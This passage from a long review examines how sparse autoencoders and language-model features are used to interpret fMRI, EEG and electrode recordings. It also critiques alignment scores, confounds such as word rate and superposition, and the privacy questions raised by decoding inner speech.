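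The team decomposed each region separately. Besides SAEs, they tried three older methods that neuroscientists already used on fMRI. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the readings vary most. Independent component analysis (ICA) finds components that are as statistically independent as possible, and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) represents the readings as sums of patterns that contain no negative numbers. Of these four methods, only the SAE came from AI, although sparse coding started in visual neuroscience. The SAEs had up to four times as many features as voxels.

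For each pattern, Wasserman and colleagues then collected the photographs that evoked it most strongly. Interpretability researchers do the same with text. In 2021, according to Heap and colleagues, Yun and colleagues found the tokens that most activated each dictionary entry and inspected them by hand. Wasserman and colleagues had few photographs per person, so they used an encoding model to predict how each participant's brain would respond to about 120,000 more that no participant had seen. Each pattern's set contained six photographs with measured responses and ten with predicted ones.

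Next, a vision-language model captioned each photograph, and a language model read the captions and suggested what at least half of them had in common. This step follows the automated explanations that Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023 for neurons in language models. The team split the work between two models because vision-language models that saw all the images at once often suggested something wrong or too general.

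Explaining every pattern this way would have taken too many resources, so the team explained just over 10,000 promising ones and merged the suggestions into a dictionary of about 1,300 concepts. They then labelled every photograph with the concepts it shows. CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image, shortlisted 300 concepts per photograph, and a label counted only if a vision-language model output "true" twice. Once the photographs are labelled, checking a new pattern only requires counting labels. The nearest precedent in AI is Network Dissection, a 2017 method that compares the units of a vision network with a fixed list of labelled concepts.

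The last stage is automatic scoring. Researchers often test the explanation of a language model feature by giving it to a second model and asking that model to pick out the texts that activate the feature. BrainExplore instead scores a pattern by the share of its top 0.2% of photographs that carry the label, and multiplies the scores of rare concepts by up to two. The team chose the best match on half the photographs and reported scores from the other half.

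These scores are based on few images. The top 0.2% of 10,000 photographs is 20, or ten after the split, so a rare concept could pass the threshold of 0.5 if three of the ten showed it. Passing 0.8 would require at least five. The labels also overlap. One photograph of a surfer has the labels "foam", "horizon", "sunny day" and "legs extended" as well as "surfing", and a pattern that responds to one of these could be given the name of another.

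### How much the SAE contributed

The table gives the number of concepts, out of about 1,300, that matched at least one pattern, averaged over the eight participants. "Raw voxels" means the team treated each voxel as a separate pattern.

| Method | Measured only, above 0.5 | Measured only, above 0.8 | With predicted responses, above 0.5 | With predicted responses, above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
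| Raw voxels | 42.1 | 4.5 | 86.5 | 15.9 |
| PCA | 20.4 | 4.2 | 78.5 | 11.1 |
| NMF | 19.2 | 3.0 | 61.5 | 10.4 |
| ICA | 11.8 | 2.9 | 207.0 | 34.9 |
| SAE | 104.6 | 17.8 | 218.9 | 50.5 |
| SAE and ICA together | 104.5 | 17.9 | 250.1 | 58.0 |

On measured responses alone, the SAEs matched five times as many concepts as PCA and nine times as many as ICA. All three older methods did worse than raw voxels, so raw voxels are the fairer comparison, and the SAEs matched 2.5 times as many concepts as they did. The SAEs still matched only 8% of the dictionary, or 1.3% at the stricter threshold.

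With the predicted responses added, ICA matched nearly as many concepts as the SAEs. The difference of 12 concepts at the 0.5 threshold is smaller than the standard error of either average, and ICA matched more concepts than the SAEs in three of the eight participants. The SAEs had a clearer lead above 0.8. The two methods also found partly different patterns. In the first participant's body area, the patterns for soccer, frisbee and jumping came from ICA, while others, such as surfing and tooth-brushing, came from SAEs.

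The team used the added predicted responses both to train the decompositions and to find and score the top photographs. A further comparison, for the first participant only, separates the effects of these two uses. It gives the percentage of concepts matched above 0.5, pooling several runs of ICA and of the SAE.

| Method | Trained and scored on measured responses | Trained on both kinds, scored on measured | Trained and scored on both kinds |
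|---|---|---|---|
| Raw voxels | 3.2% | 3.8% | 6.7% |
| ICA | 0.8% | 10.0% | 18.3% |
| SAE | 6.0% | 8.2% | 17.4% |

Raw voxels involve no training, yet their score varied between 3.2% and 3.8%, which suggests that differences of half a point mean little. For the SAEs, synthetic training data added about 2 points and synthetic data in the scoring added about 9. A single SAE stayed at 5.6% despite the extra training data. The extra training data alone raised ICA from almost nothing to 10%, after which it beat the SAEs even when only measured responses were scored. SAEs seem to have an advantage mainly when recordings are scarce, as they usually are in brain research.

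Some of the increase in scores from synthetic responses is unproblematic, because they contain no scanner noise and a larger pool of photographs has more good examples of each concept. But synthetic responses also reflect how the encoding model processes pictures. If it predicts similar responses to all surfing photographs, a "surfing" pattern may be coherent partly because of that model. Wasserman and colleagues stress that the decompositions use no image features or labels. That is true for the measured responses, but the predicted ones come from a model that takes images as input.

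Sparsity made a moderate difference. Among the largest autoencoders, the one without a sparsity penalty matched 18.2% of concepts for the first participant, and the one with the strongest penalty matched 25.0%. These figures come from the photographs the team used to choose models. On held-out photographs, the sparse model matched 15.7%, so many of the matches did not hold for new images.

The headline count of "thousands of interpretable patterns" also needs careful interpretation, because many patterns share a concept. On measured responses, one SAE per region gave 17,242 patterns above the 0.5 threshold for the first participant. Even after the team removed near-duplicates, these covered only about 75 concepts, an average of around 230 patterns each.

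### Ten thousand photographs against billions of tokens

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 33,000 features on 8 billion tokens, or about 240,000 tokens per feature. Korznikov and colleagues used 500 million tokens for about 74,000 features, or nearly 7,000 tokens per feature. In BrainExplore, a region of 2,000 voxels with four features per voxel would have 8,000 features and about 10,000 measured responses, or little more than one response per feature. Including predicted responses raises this to about 16 responses per feature.

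More scanning cannot close a gap of this size. Synthetic responses are easy to generate, but the encoding model that produces them was trained on real scans. It can smooth out noise and fill in combinations close to those in the scans, but its predictions won't contain fine distinctions that were absent from the scans.

### SAEs inside models of neural data

Researchers can partly avoid this shortage by training the SAE on an artificial network that was trained on recordings from many brains, but the SAE's features then describe the brains only indirectly.

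Freeman, Shamash and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, applied a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to POYO+, a transformer (the type of network behind language models) that decodes what a mouse sees from its visual cortex. POYO+ learned from recordings of 256 mice made with calcium imaging, in which a fluorescent protein reveals the activity of individual neurons. The SAE expanded the 64 numbers that POYO+ computes just before its final output into 192 features. It was a TopK SAE, which limits the number of active features directly, in this case to the 20 strongest each time.

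The mice watched striped patterns that drifted in one of eight directions and flickered at one of five rates. POYO+ identified the direction and the flicker rate each about 45% of the time, compared with 12.5% and 20% for guessing. Inserting the SAE lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points. The SAE recovered 88.5% of the variance in the original activations, and its features were more selective than the original units. The median feature responded to 40% of the combinations of direction and flicker rate, compared with 90% for the median unit.

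Freeman and colleagues also tested the effect of removing features. Removing the features for one direction mainly impaired recognition of that direction. They also found features that indicated which genetically defined type of neuron a recording came from, although the network had not been trained to identify neuron types. Removing the features for SST neurons cut the accuracy of identifying them from 0.73 to 0.56 but did not affect the identification of another type.

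Freeman and colleagues suggest that developers of brain-computer interfaces could use this to protect privacy by deleting sensitive information from a decoder while keeping the decoder useful. Their own result shows that this is difficult, since some features mixed the two cell types and much of the information remained after the deletion. Anyone relying on such a filter would need to check what a determined analyst could still recover.

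The second case uses BrainLM, a network that Ortega Caro, de Oliveira Fonseca and colleagues (*BrainLM*) trained on 6,700 hours of fMRI to predict hidden parts of the recordings. An anonymous team has released a *BatchTopK sparse autoencoder over BrainLM token activations*. The team built it to break down the network's prediction of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, into contributions from single features. They trained it on 499,000 activation vectors from scans of 656 people at rest and kept another 280 people aside for testing. The autoencoder turns 512 activations into 4,096 features, of which 3,781 are ever active and an average of 32 are active at a time. It leaves 8.1% of the variance unexplained.

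This would be a worrying use of resting scans if the predictions were good. *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (2026) tested the 650-million-parameter version of BrainLM on predicting cognitive ability and found a correlation of only 0.003. Predictions from simple correlations between the activity of different brain regions reached 0.393 on the same input. The released SAE uses a 13-million-parameter version, so the result may not carry over. But the comparison shows why a low reconstruction error isn't enough. An SAE can reconstruct a network's activations almost perfectly even if the network contains little information about the trait someone wants to predict.

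### Whether the known weaknesses of SAEs are worse on brain data

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random initialization. The two SAEs shared 30% of their features for the language model Llama 3 8B and 42% for the much smaller Pythia 160M. Many of the features that appeared in only one SAE had sensible explanations, so a feature that is easy to explain won't necessarily reappear when an SAE is retrained from a different initialization.

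Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a partial defence. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that an average feature reappeared in about three quarters of the other runs. Removing the features that almost never reappeared barely affected the reconstruction, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of stable features. As a group, the unstable features also covered much the same part of activation space in every run, so different SAEs apparently divided the same information in different ways.

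If this holds for brains, an unstable SAE would be a bigger problem for science than for decoding. Two SAEs that split the same information differently could support equally accurate predictions, but a neuroscientist reading their labels would get two different accounts of what the region represents.

Brain data probably makes the instability worse. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap between runs grew with longer training and shrank as the SAE got larger, and BrainExplore trains large SAEs on very little data. Rare features are the least stable. In GPT-2, the unstable features were active on an average of 0.18% of tokens. A brain feature that rare would appear in 18 of a participant's 10,000 responses, each of them noisy. However, BrainExplore uses a ReLU design with a sparsity penalty, which gave more stable features than TopK in Paulo and Belrose's tests. The SAEs for POYO+ and BrainLM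 use TopK or a close variant.

A second criticism is that the usual tests of SAEs are too easy to pass. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and checked which ones SAEs recovered. Three of the four types they tested found only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common, while explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, found 43%. BatchTopK, which the anonymous team used on BrainLM, was among the three that did badly.

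They also trained SAEs on real language models while keeping some of the SAEs' parts fixed at random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on automatic interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, and did equally well at editing what a model knows using features. Heap and colleagues had earlier found similar scores when they randomised the language model instead.

Neuroscientists can't randomise a brain's connections and scan it again, so they lack the most informative of these controls. They could still hold an SAE's patterns at random values, as Korznikov and colleagues did, or run the whole BrainExplore pipeline on responses from an encoding model with random weights. If the pipeline still found "surfing" and "stone building" in those responses, the meaning would be coming from the photographs.

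Labels can also be wrong because of how researchers test them. Researchers often argue that a feature stands for X if removing X from the input changes the feature. Cao, Li and Zhu (2026), in *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, tested this argument on SAEs inside networks that process EEG. They compared the effect of removing the alpha rhythm (8 to 12 Hz) with that of removing an equally wide band at 30 to 34 Hz. Across 27 combinations of network, dataset and layer, removing alpha changed the SAE features 7.33 times as much on average, which looks like strong evidence that the features track alpha.

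But EEG signals are much stronger at low frequencies, so removing alpha also removes far more of the signal. When Cao and colleagues weakened the larger edit until both edits distorted the recording equally, the ratio fell to 1.42, and alpha no longer had the larger effect in eight of the 27 combinations. The features that had seemed most responsive to alpha correlated only weakly with the amount of alpha in unedited recordings. The exact ratio is uncertain because the test data came from as few as two people for one dataset. Still, a researcher who skipped the matching step would have named a set of "alpha features" on poor evidence.

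BrainExplore's labels have a related weakness. Photographs of surfing nearly always contain water, so a pattern labeled "surfing" may respond to waves instead. *From Activation to Causality* describes BrainCause, which edits the concept out of a photograph while keeping the rest, adds images with likely confounders, and checks whether the response follows the concept. BrainCause uses responses predicted by an encoding model rather than measured in a brain, but it could still reveal mislabeled patterns like this one.

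Unlike people who study language models, neuroscientists can check their results against decades of independent knowledge about what brain regions do. BrainExplore found sports, hands and neckwear in the body area and landscapes and buildings in the place area, as expected. The SAE patterns also formed compact clusters on the cortex, although the SAE had no information about where the voxels were. The best matches between the first participant's patterns and other people's shared only a modest number of top photographs, but regions with similar functions resembled each other across participants. These checks make it unlikely that the patterns are pure artefacts, but the checks are too coarse to confirm that the body area has a separate representation of frisbee.

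Other ways of dividing up the signal may also work better than SAEs. *Prototypes of the Mind* (2026) compares SAE features from a vision model with "prototypes", its own type of visual feature, as predictors of brain activity. The prototypes predicted fMRI more accurately and gave more coherent descriptions of brain regions, such as close-up faces for an area that responds to faces.

### What someone could do with the labels

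BrainExplore names the patterns that photographs evoke, so the team has to know which photograph the participant was looking at each time. Participants had to stay in a scanner long enough to see thousands of photographs, and the team fitted the decompositions to each person separately.

Someone could still run a new scan through a trained encoder and list the names of the active features as a crude way to decode what the person sees. The published scores don't show how well this would work, because they measure how many of a feature's strongest responses involve, for example, surfing, rather than how many surfing photographs produce a strong response. If a participant saw 200 surfing photographs and ten of them produced the surfing feature's ten strongest responses, the feature would get a perfect score even if it stayed inactive for the other 190.

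A purpose-built decoder would be the more obvious choice for decoding, and so far interpretable features have not made such decoders more accurate. *Bridging Brains and Concepts* inserted a layer of understandable concepts into BrainDiffuser, a system that reconstructs pictures from fMRI. This reduced the similarity between the reconstructed and original pictures, as measured by CLIP, by up to 4%, but it let researchers see which voxels supported which concept. Members of the BrainExplore team have also worked on an image decoder, Brain-IT, as a separate project.

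Private thoughts are harder to decode. An SAE trained on scans of someone daydreaming would find recurring patterns, but an analyst would have no photographs to help label them. The analyst could try reusing labels from scans of the same person looking at pictures, but would then have to show that imagining a beach activates the same features as seeing one.

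## Explaining brain responses with features from language models

Because brain scans are scarce, some researchers instead train the sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a language model's activations, which are easy to collect, and then use the SAE's features to predict brain activity. They need brain recordings only for the second step, a linear regression like the Texas team's.

When a person and a language model receive the same text, the model's activations predict activity in the person's language areas better than chance. Researchers call this model-brain alignment, and critics have complained that it only relates one black box to another. In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Michael Lepori, Kendrick Kay and Greta Tuckute tried to make the model's side of the comparison understandable by replacing its activations with features that a person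 can interpret.

### How researchers measure alignment

The usual measure is predictive accuracy. Researchers fit an encoding model to some of the brain responses, predict the rest, and compute the correlation for each voxel:

r = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

Here pᵢ is the predicted response to sentence i, yᵢ is the measured response, and the bars mark averages. Suppose a model predicts responses of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to four sentences, and the scanner measures 2, 1, 4 and 3. The top of the fraction is 3 and the bottom is 5, so r = 0.6.

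Even a perfect model would fall short of 1, because a voxel's reading differs each time the person hears the same sentence. The noise ceiling is the highest correlation that this noise allows. If s is the ratio of signal to noise in a single hearing (both as standard deviations), and researchers average n hearings, the ceiling is

√(s² / (s² + 1/n))

For most of their analyses, Lepori and colleagues kept only voxels with s above 0.4 and averaged responses over three hearings, so the ceiling for the noisiest of these voxels is about 0.57. Dividing a raw correlation of 0.3 by that ceiling gives a normalised score of 0.53, which looks much stronger. *SCRIBE* (2026), which predicts fMRI responses to stories from readable features, also normalises its scores and leaves out voxels with a ceiling below 0.4, so scores like these describe the best-measured parts of the brain.

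The other measure compares representational geometry, meaning which inputs a system treats as similar. In representational similarity analysis (RSA), researchers take every pair of inputs and multiply the two response vectors together:

Mᵢⱼ = yᵢ · yⱼ

Researchers compute the similarity between each pair of sentences, once from the model's activations and once from the brain's responses, and then correlate the two lists of similarities. Suppose the model's similarities are 0.9 for a dog sentence and a cat sentence, 0.2 for dog and tax, and 0.1 for cat and tax, and the brain's similarities for the same pairs are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The correlation is 0.92. Three pairs are too few to draw a conclusion from, but 200 sentences give 19,900 pairs.

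RSA requires no regression and can compare systems with different numbers of units, but it doesn't show what any particular voxel responds to. A Texas-type decoder has to predict the responses of individual voxels, so predictive accuracy is the relevant measure for decoding.

### Eighteen features per voxel

Eight people listened to 200 varied sentences in a 7-tesla scanner, hearing each sentence three times. Lepori and colleagues ran the same sentences through Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, and recorded the twelfth layer's 2,304 activations for each token. They converted these into features with two SAEs that other researchers had trained, then averaged each feature over the sentence.

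One was a JumpReLU SAE with about 16,400 features. This common design sets a feature to zero unless it passes a learned threshold. The other was a Matryoshka SAE with about 32,000 features in five nested sets. Its first 128 features must roughly reconstruct the activations by themselves, and each later set reduces the remaining error. The early features therefore tend to be broad and the late ones specific.

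The team added one more predictor, surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the language model gave a token. In base 2, a token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a token with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Average surprisal is a standard measure of how hard a sentence is to process. Including it separately lets the team distinguish voxels that respond to difficulty from voxels that respond to what the sentence is about.

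Each regression had 160 training sentences and up to 32,000 features, so ordinary regression would have fitted noise. The team first kept the 8,000 features that individually best predicted the voxel's response. They then used lasso regression, which penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values and, unlike ridge regression, sets many weights to exactly zero. Finally, they fitted a ridge regression to the remaining features and surprisal.

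The Matryoshka features predicted voxel responses about as well as the dense activations did, using an average of 18 features per voxel. The JumpReLU features did somewhat worse. Both did better than a control with mismatched features.

For voxels that an earlier study had linked to processing difficulty, adding thousands of candidate features brought no significant improvement over surprisal alone. Someone who recorded only these voxels could learn that a sentence was hard to follow, but probably not much about its topic. The features did help with voxels that the same study had linked to abstract or concrete meaning. In 144 of 160 "abstract" voxels, activity rose with a feature for emotions and relationships, and in 156 it fell with a feature for scenery.

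That mostly confirms what researchers already believed. A more interesting test involved "ghost" voxels, which respond reliably to sentences but fit neither the difficulty dimension nor the abstract-concrete one. The features predicted these badly on average, with a normalised score of about 0.1, but 32 of the 160 shared a set of ten features, including ones for relationships, pronouns and people doing things.

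Lepori and colleagues then searched another 1,490 ghost voxels for the same profile. In the five participants who had more than a few matching voxels, 143 of 178 matches (80%) were in the left temporoparietal junction, a region that neuroscientists associate with thinking about other people's minds. Of the voxels that the ten features predicted well but with the wrong signs, only 20 of 86 (23%) were in that region. The team hadn't used anatomy to choose the voxels, so their location is independent evidence for the label. But the profile didn't clearly appear in the other three participants, and nobody ran the standard task for locating this region in each person. A stronger test would be to play new sentences about people and check whether these voxels respond.

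The labels are less reliable for single voxels than for groups. When the team repeated the analysis on each half of the sentences, the two top-15 lists contained 19 different features, 11 of which were on both. For a typical single voxel, only 19 to 24% of the features selected in either half were selected in both. This is far above chance with 32,000 features to choose from, but most of a single voxel's explanation still depends on which sentences the person heard. It also depends on the SAE, since retraining one can produce a different dictionary.

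### Why broad features predicted best

The 128 broadest Matryoshka features predicted responses in the brain's language areas better than the other 30,000 or so combined. Lepori and colleagues take this as a sign that brains and language models organise language in some of the same broad ways.

The researchers acknowledge that the limits of fMRI could explain the result instead. Each voxel pools the activity of so many neurons that fine distinctions may average out even if the neurons encode them. Specific features also had few chances to appear in the sentences, and about three quarters of the features in the last set were never active. But each set contained dozens of features that were active in at least 50 sentences, and the researchers found the same pattern with five-minute stories. A shortage of active features therefore can't fully explain the result, but the coarseness of fMRI still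 could.

*Back to the Feature* (Kleinman and Goldstein, 2026) provides some early evidence from electrodes on the surface of the cortex in people listening to a narrative. When a language model's ordinary activations were used to predict the recordings, different brain regions and moments seemed to depend on much the same information. With sparse autoencoder (SAE) features and lasso regression, one set of features predicted a temporal region and another a frontal region, and the sets also differed between the moments before and after a word began. The regions and moments had looked alike because the model's units each mixed several features.

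### Reading the weights

An encoding model built on dense activations has a weight for every unit, but these weights are hard to interpret without sparse features. *Disentangling Superpositions* (Zeng and Gallant, 2025) explains that when features are in superposition, different combinations of them can predict identical brain activity.

Suppose a model with two units represents time as (1, 0), space as (0, 1) and number as (1, 1). If a regression predicting a voxel's response gives each unit a weight of 1, the voxel might respond to number, or equally to time and space, and a neuroscientist can't tell which from the two weights. If time, space and number each had a separate predictor, the regression could give them separate weights.

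Zeng and Gallant therefore converted dense word vectors into a larger set of sparse, non-negative "concept atoms". In fMRI recordings of people listening to stories, the atoms predicted brain activity as well as dense features did. They also let the researchers separate the overlapping maps of time, space and number on the cortex.

Lepori and colleagues tried 1,000 of these atoms on their own sentences and found that their SAE features predicted better than the atoms did. One possible reason is that Gemma's activations depend on context, while the atoms describe single words. But the atoms came from work on stories, and averaging them over isolated sentences may have put them at a disadvantage.

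In both projects, the sparse features made the model easier to interpret but did not clearly improve its predictions. Murphy and colleagues had found much the same with sparse word vectors in 2012.

### What a correlation of 0.285 means

In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) asked which kinds of feature are responsible for the alignment between language models and brains. They trained SAEs on GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B, had GPT-4 sort the features into categories such as semantic and syntactic, and had two graduate students check a sample. They then used the features to predict the fMRI responses of eight people who had each heard about six hours of stories. The table shows their results for GPT-2 XL's best layer.

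| Features used | Average correlation (r) | r² |
|---|---|---|
| All SAE features | 0.304 | 9.2% |
| Semantic features only | 0.285 | 8.1% |
| Random features, same total variance | 0.213 | 4.5% |
| Random features, same number | 0.198 | 3.9% |
| Everything except semantic features | 0.189 | 3.6% |
| Syntactic features only | 0.127 | 1.6% |

The feature categories overlap a great deal in what they predict. Semantic features alone reached 94% of the full score, but a random selection of the same number of features reached 65%, and the features left after removing all the semantic ones reached 62%. Guo and colleagues estimate that 52% of the explained variance belongs uniquely to semantic features. I think that figure is more informative than the 94%, which includes variance that other features can also explain.

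An r of 0.285 means that the features account for about 8% of the variation in a voxel's readings. The typical error is only 4% smaller than it would be if one always guessed the voxel's average. If the readings are normally distributed, the model would correctly predict whether a reading is above or below average about 59% of the time. These scores are not divided by a noise ceiling, so much of the remaining 92% is noise that no model could predict.

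A weak prediction can still be enough to identify a story. At one image every two seconds, a ten-minute story gives 300 readings per voxel. The correlation with the wrong story's predictions would typically differ from zero by about 0.06 by chance, so 0.285 stands out even for one voxel. Successive readings resemble each other, which makes larger chance correlations more likely, but a decoder can also combine thousands of voxels. Choosing a single word is much harder because only a few readings bear on it. This fits the Texas results, where the decoder often captured the gist but missed the wording.

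Guo and colleagues also used older neuroscience to predict in advance which of five brain regions should respond to which of five kinds of meaning, marking ten of the 25 combinations. Seven combinations were statistically significant, and six of those were among the ten, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The result is plausible, but some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The researchers report seven significant combinations but list eight. They also report that removing the semantic features lowered r² by 0.14, although the full model's r² was only 0.092.

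### Scores that simple signals can reproduce

Two of the features that Lepori and colleagues found most often in the language areas have no obvious connection with meaning. Both are active on the first token of a sentence. Averaging over the sentence turns them into a measure of its length in tokens, because an activation of 12 on the first token becomes 1.2 over ten tokens and 0.8 over fifteen. All the sentences had the same number of words, so the averaged features probably track rare words, which language models split into several tokens. With dense activations, nobody would have noticed that part of the prediction came from the number of tokens.

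Similar signals have misled researchers on a larger scale. In an influential 2021 study, Schrimpf and colleagues tested how well 43 language models predicted three sets of brain recordings. GPT-2 XL did best and seemed to explain all the explainable variance in one set. Models that were better at predicting the next word also seemed to predict the recordings better, which suggested that the brain works by prediction.

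Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, reanalysed the same recordings. The original study had assigned sentences to training and test sets at random, so neighbouring sentences from one passage could be split between the two. Brain signals change slowly, partly for reasons unrelated to the text, so a model can score well just by treating neighbouring moments as similar. Hadidi and colleagues built a model that does only this and contains no information about language. It matched or beat GPT-2 XL on all three datasets.

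When they held out whole passages or stories, this model's score fell to zero, as it should, while GPT-2 XL's fell but stayed well above zero. They then tried to reproduce GPT-2 XL's remaining score with simple predictors. These were position within the text, word rate (how many words fall within each measurement) and, for the passages, GloVe, an older set of word vectors that ignores context.

| Recordings | Share of GPT-2 XL's explained variance that the time-only model reproduced (random split) | Share that simple predictors reproduced (whole texts held out) |
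|---|---|---|
| fMRI, short passages | Over 80% | Over 85% |
| Electrodes on the cortex, sentences | Over 50% | Over 80% |
| fMRI, stories | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

The link between predicting words and predicting brain responses also disappeared among models that use context. Position and word rate accounted for over 98% of what an untrained GPT-2 XL could explain, which removes most of the reason to think these networks' design is brain-like even before training.

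Some of the alignment is still real. GloVe encodes what words mean, so the 85% for passages includes information about meaning. Position can also track changes in content, for example when every passage follows the same plan. Hadidi and colleagues limit their conclusions to these three datasets, and of the 28 studies they reviewed that used other recordings, only one had split the data at random. Studies with longer stories and more data often find that better language models predict brains better.

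Holding out whole stories isn't a complete fix, though. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026), the AI model Claude Opus 4.7 searched through thousands of encoding models for story-listening fMRI. The score jumped when the search added features for timing within the scan, even on ten stories the search had never used. Brain signals apparently change in similar ways at the start or end of every scan, whatever the story. After the researchers cut 30 images from each end of the scans and ran a new search, the best model was a readable lexicon that sorts words into 43 categories. It scored 0.0851, slightly above GPT-2 XL's 0.0826.

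The newer SAE studies vary in how well they handle these problems. Lepori and colleagues used separate sentences of equal length in a mixed order, which avoids most of the problems with word rate and neighbouring passages. When they repeated the analysis on stories, they held out whole stories and ignored the first 100 seconds of each when choosing features and scoring. Guo and colleagues also held out whole stories and compared their results with random features, but they describe no control for word rate in their fMRI models. Their method adds up the contributions of the words near each image, so the values of almost any features will rise when the speaker talks faster. This may be one reason random features did so well. *Independent-Component-Based Encoding Models of Brain Activity During Story Comprehension* (2026) handles these problems more directly by including word rate and surprisal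 as predictors alongside the language model's activations.

Even a score free of these confounds wouldn't show that a brain and a model work in the same way. *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* points out that researchers often make the mistake of inferring this similarity from accurate predictions. A model that closely resembled the brain should predict its activity, but a model that works differently can predict it too. Zhang and colleagues give the example of predicting responses to grammar from simple word statistics, without any analysis of sentence structure.

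Someone building a decoder can tolerate that. Word rate is a more practical problem, because a system that mainly tracks how fast a person is hearing words will get a respectable alignment score but reveal very little about which words they were.

### How superposition can hide alignment

Alignment scores can also be too low when two networks store the same features in different arrangements. Suppose two networks have two units each, and both store the features dog, cat, tax and rain as arrows, each pointing east, west, north or south. The first network puts dog opposite tax and cat opposite rain, while the second puts dog opposite cat and tax opposite rain. If only one feature is present at a time, anyone who knows the arrows can read all four features from either network. Yet over many such inputs, RSA gives a similarity of only 0.5, and a linear regression from one network to the other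 explains only half the variance.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, by Sunny Liu, Habon Issa and colleagues, derives the general result. If z is the list of feature strengths and the network's activations are y = Az, then the similarity of two inputs is

yᵢ · yⱼ = zᵢᵀGzⱼ, where G = AᵀA

The matrix G records how much the features' directions overlap. For uncorrelated features and many inputs, the RSA score of two networks a and b approaches

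Tr(G_a G_b) / √(Tr(G_a²) × Tr(G_b²))

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The features themselves have dropped out, and only their arrangement matters. In the example above, the top is 4 and the bottom is 8, which gives 0.5.

If both networks arrange n features at random over m units, the expected alignment score is roughly m/(m + n). Two networks that store the same 1,000 features in 100 units would score about 0.09. Under compressed sensing theory, if only about ten features are active at a time, a number of units on the order of 10 × ln(1,000/10), or about 46, is enough to recover them all. So the two networks could look almost unrelated without having lost any information. Liu and colleagues trained SAEs on simulated networks like these and found much of the missing alignment when they compared the recovered features.

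Random arrangement is close to a worst case, because networks that learn from similar data may arrange their features in similar ways. But some evidence suggests that the effect matters for brains. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) found that vision models usually predicted brain responses better when SAE features replaced the models' original units.

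Lepori and colleagues saw no such gain for language, where SAE features only matched the dense activations. They had 200 sentences to fit 32,000 features, which may have been too little data to produce a gain. It's also possible that a voxel mixes so many features that separating them in the model makes little difference. Researchers can blame a low score on superposition only if they can show that the score rises once they separate the features.

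### Whether better explanations have produced better decoders

Interpretability methods have not yet transferred to decoding brains. There seems to be no published decoder that works through SAE features of a language model. The nearest case is the image decoder in *Bridging Brains and Concepts*, which became slightly less accurate when a layer of readable concepts was added.

This isn't surprising, because a decoder of the Texas type benefits only from features that predict the scan more accurately. If sparse features predict as well as dense ones, using them instead should leave the decoded text about as good as before. Other readable features do about as well. Guo and colleagues got a correlation of 0.278, not significantly different from 0.285, with an older method that describes a text by a language model's answers to around a hundred yes-or-no questions.

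The brain recordings probably limit decoding more than our knowledge of the language model's features does. The Llama decoder that Suvakovic and colleagues built got no benefit from the scans, and a clearer list of those features wouldn't have changed that.

Researchers have been more successful at using interpretability to check what a decoder depends on. *Interpretable MEG Decoding of Perceived Speech* (2026), for example, alters a decoder's input to find out which properties of speech it uses. Other researchers use brain data to study AI models. *SAEs-BrainMap* uses responses in the human visual system to characterise the SAE features of vision models. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) identifies fewer than 200 brain-aligned features in each of three multimodal models and uses them to guide changes to the models.

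Sparse features could still help someone who doesn't need a transcript. A monitor that detects only whether a person is hearing about people, places or emotions would need a few broad features, which are the kind fMRI picks up best. Lepori and colleagues found that many features predict voxel activity in all eight participants, so such a monitor might need less data from each new person.

It is unclear how accurately features from language models could help infer a sentence's topic from a noisy brain scan, which is harder than predicting a voxel's response to a known sentence. Emotional content may be especially hard to decode. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* found two main themes in the brain responses to stories that language models fail to explain: social and emotional understanding, and physical common sense. Training GPT-2 XL further on material about these themes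 improved its match to brain responses, so newer models may already explain them better.

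## Reading silent speech from implanted electrodes

If recording quality limits decoding, electrodes inside the cortex should help, because they give the best recordings. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) used such electrodes to decode sentences that people said only in their heads. The team, led by researchers at Stanford University, also looked for ways to stop a speech implant from decoding what its user wants to keep private. To do this, they had to find out how brain activity differs between trying to speak and silently thinking the words. This is probably the clearest case so far of researchers reading a representation to protect privacy.

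Speech implants for people with paralysis usually decode attempted speech, in which the user tries to say each word even if nobody can understand the sound. Earlier research found that this is tiring and limits speed, as Kunz explains in Scientific American's *New Brain Device Is First to Read Out Inner Speech*. Decoding inner speech would spare users the effort, but the implant might also transcribe thoughts they never meant to share.

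### Four participants and seven words

The four participants had joined BrainGate2, a clinical trial of brain implants for people with paralysis. Three had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body, and one had had a stroke. Surgeons had placed arrays of 64 electrodes, each 1.5 mm long, in the precentral gyrus, a strip of cortex that helps control movement. Some arrays were in areas for the mouth and face, others in areas for the hands or eyes.

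| Participant | Age and condition | Arrays in the precentral gyrus | Word error rate for inner speech, 50-word vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| T12 | 68, ALS | 2 | 24% |
| T15 | 45, ALS | 4 | 14% |
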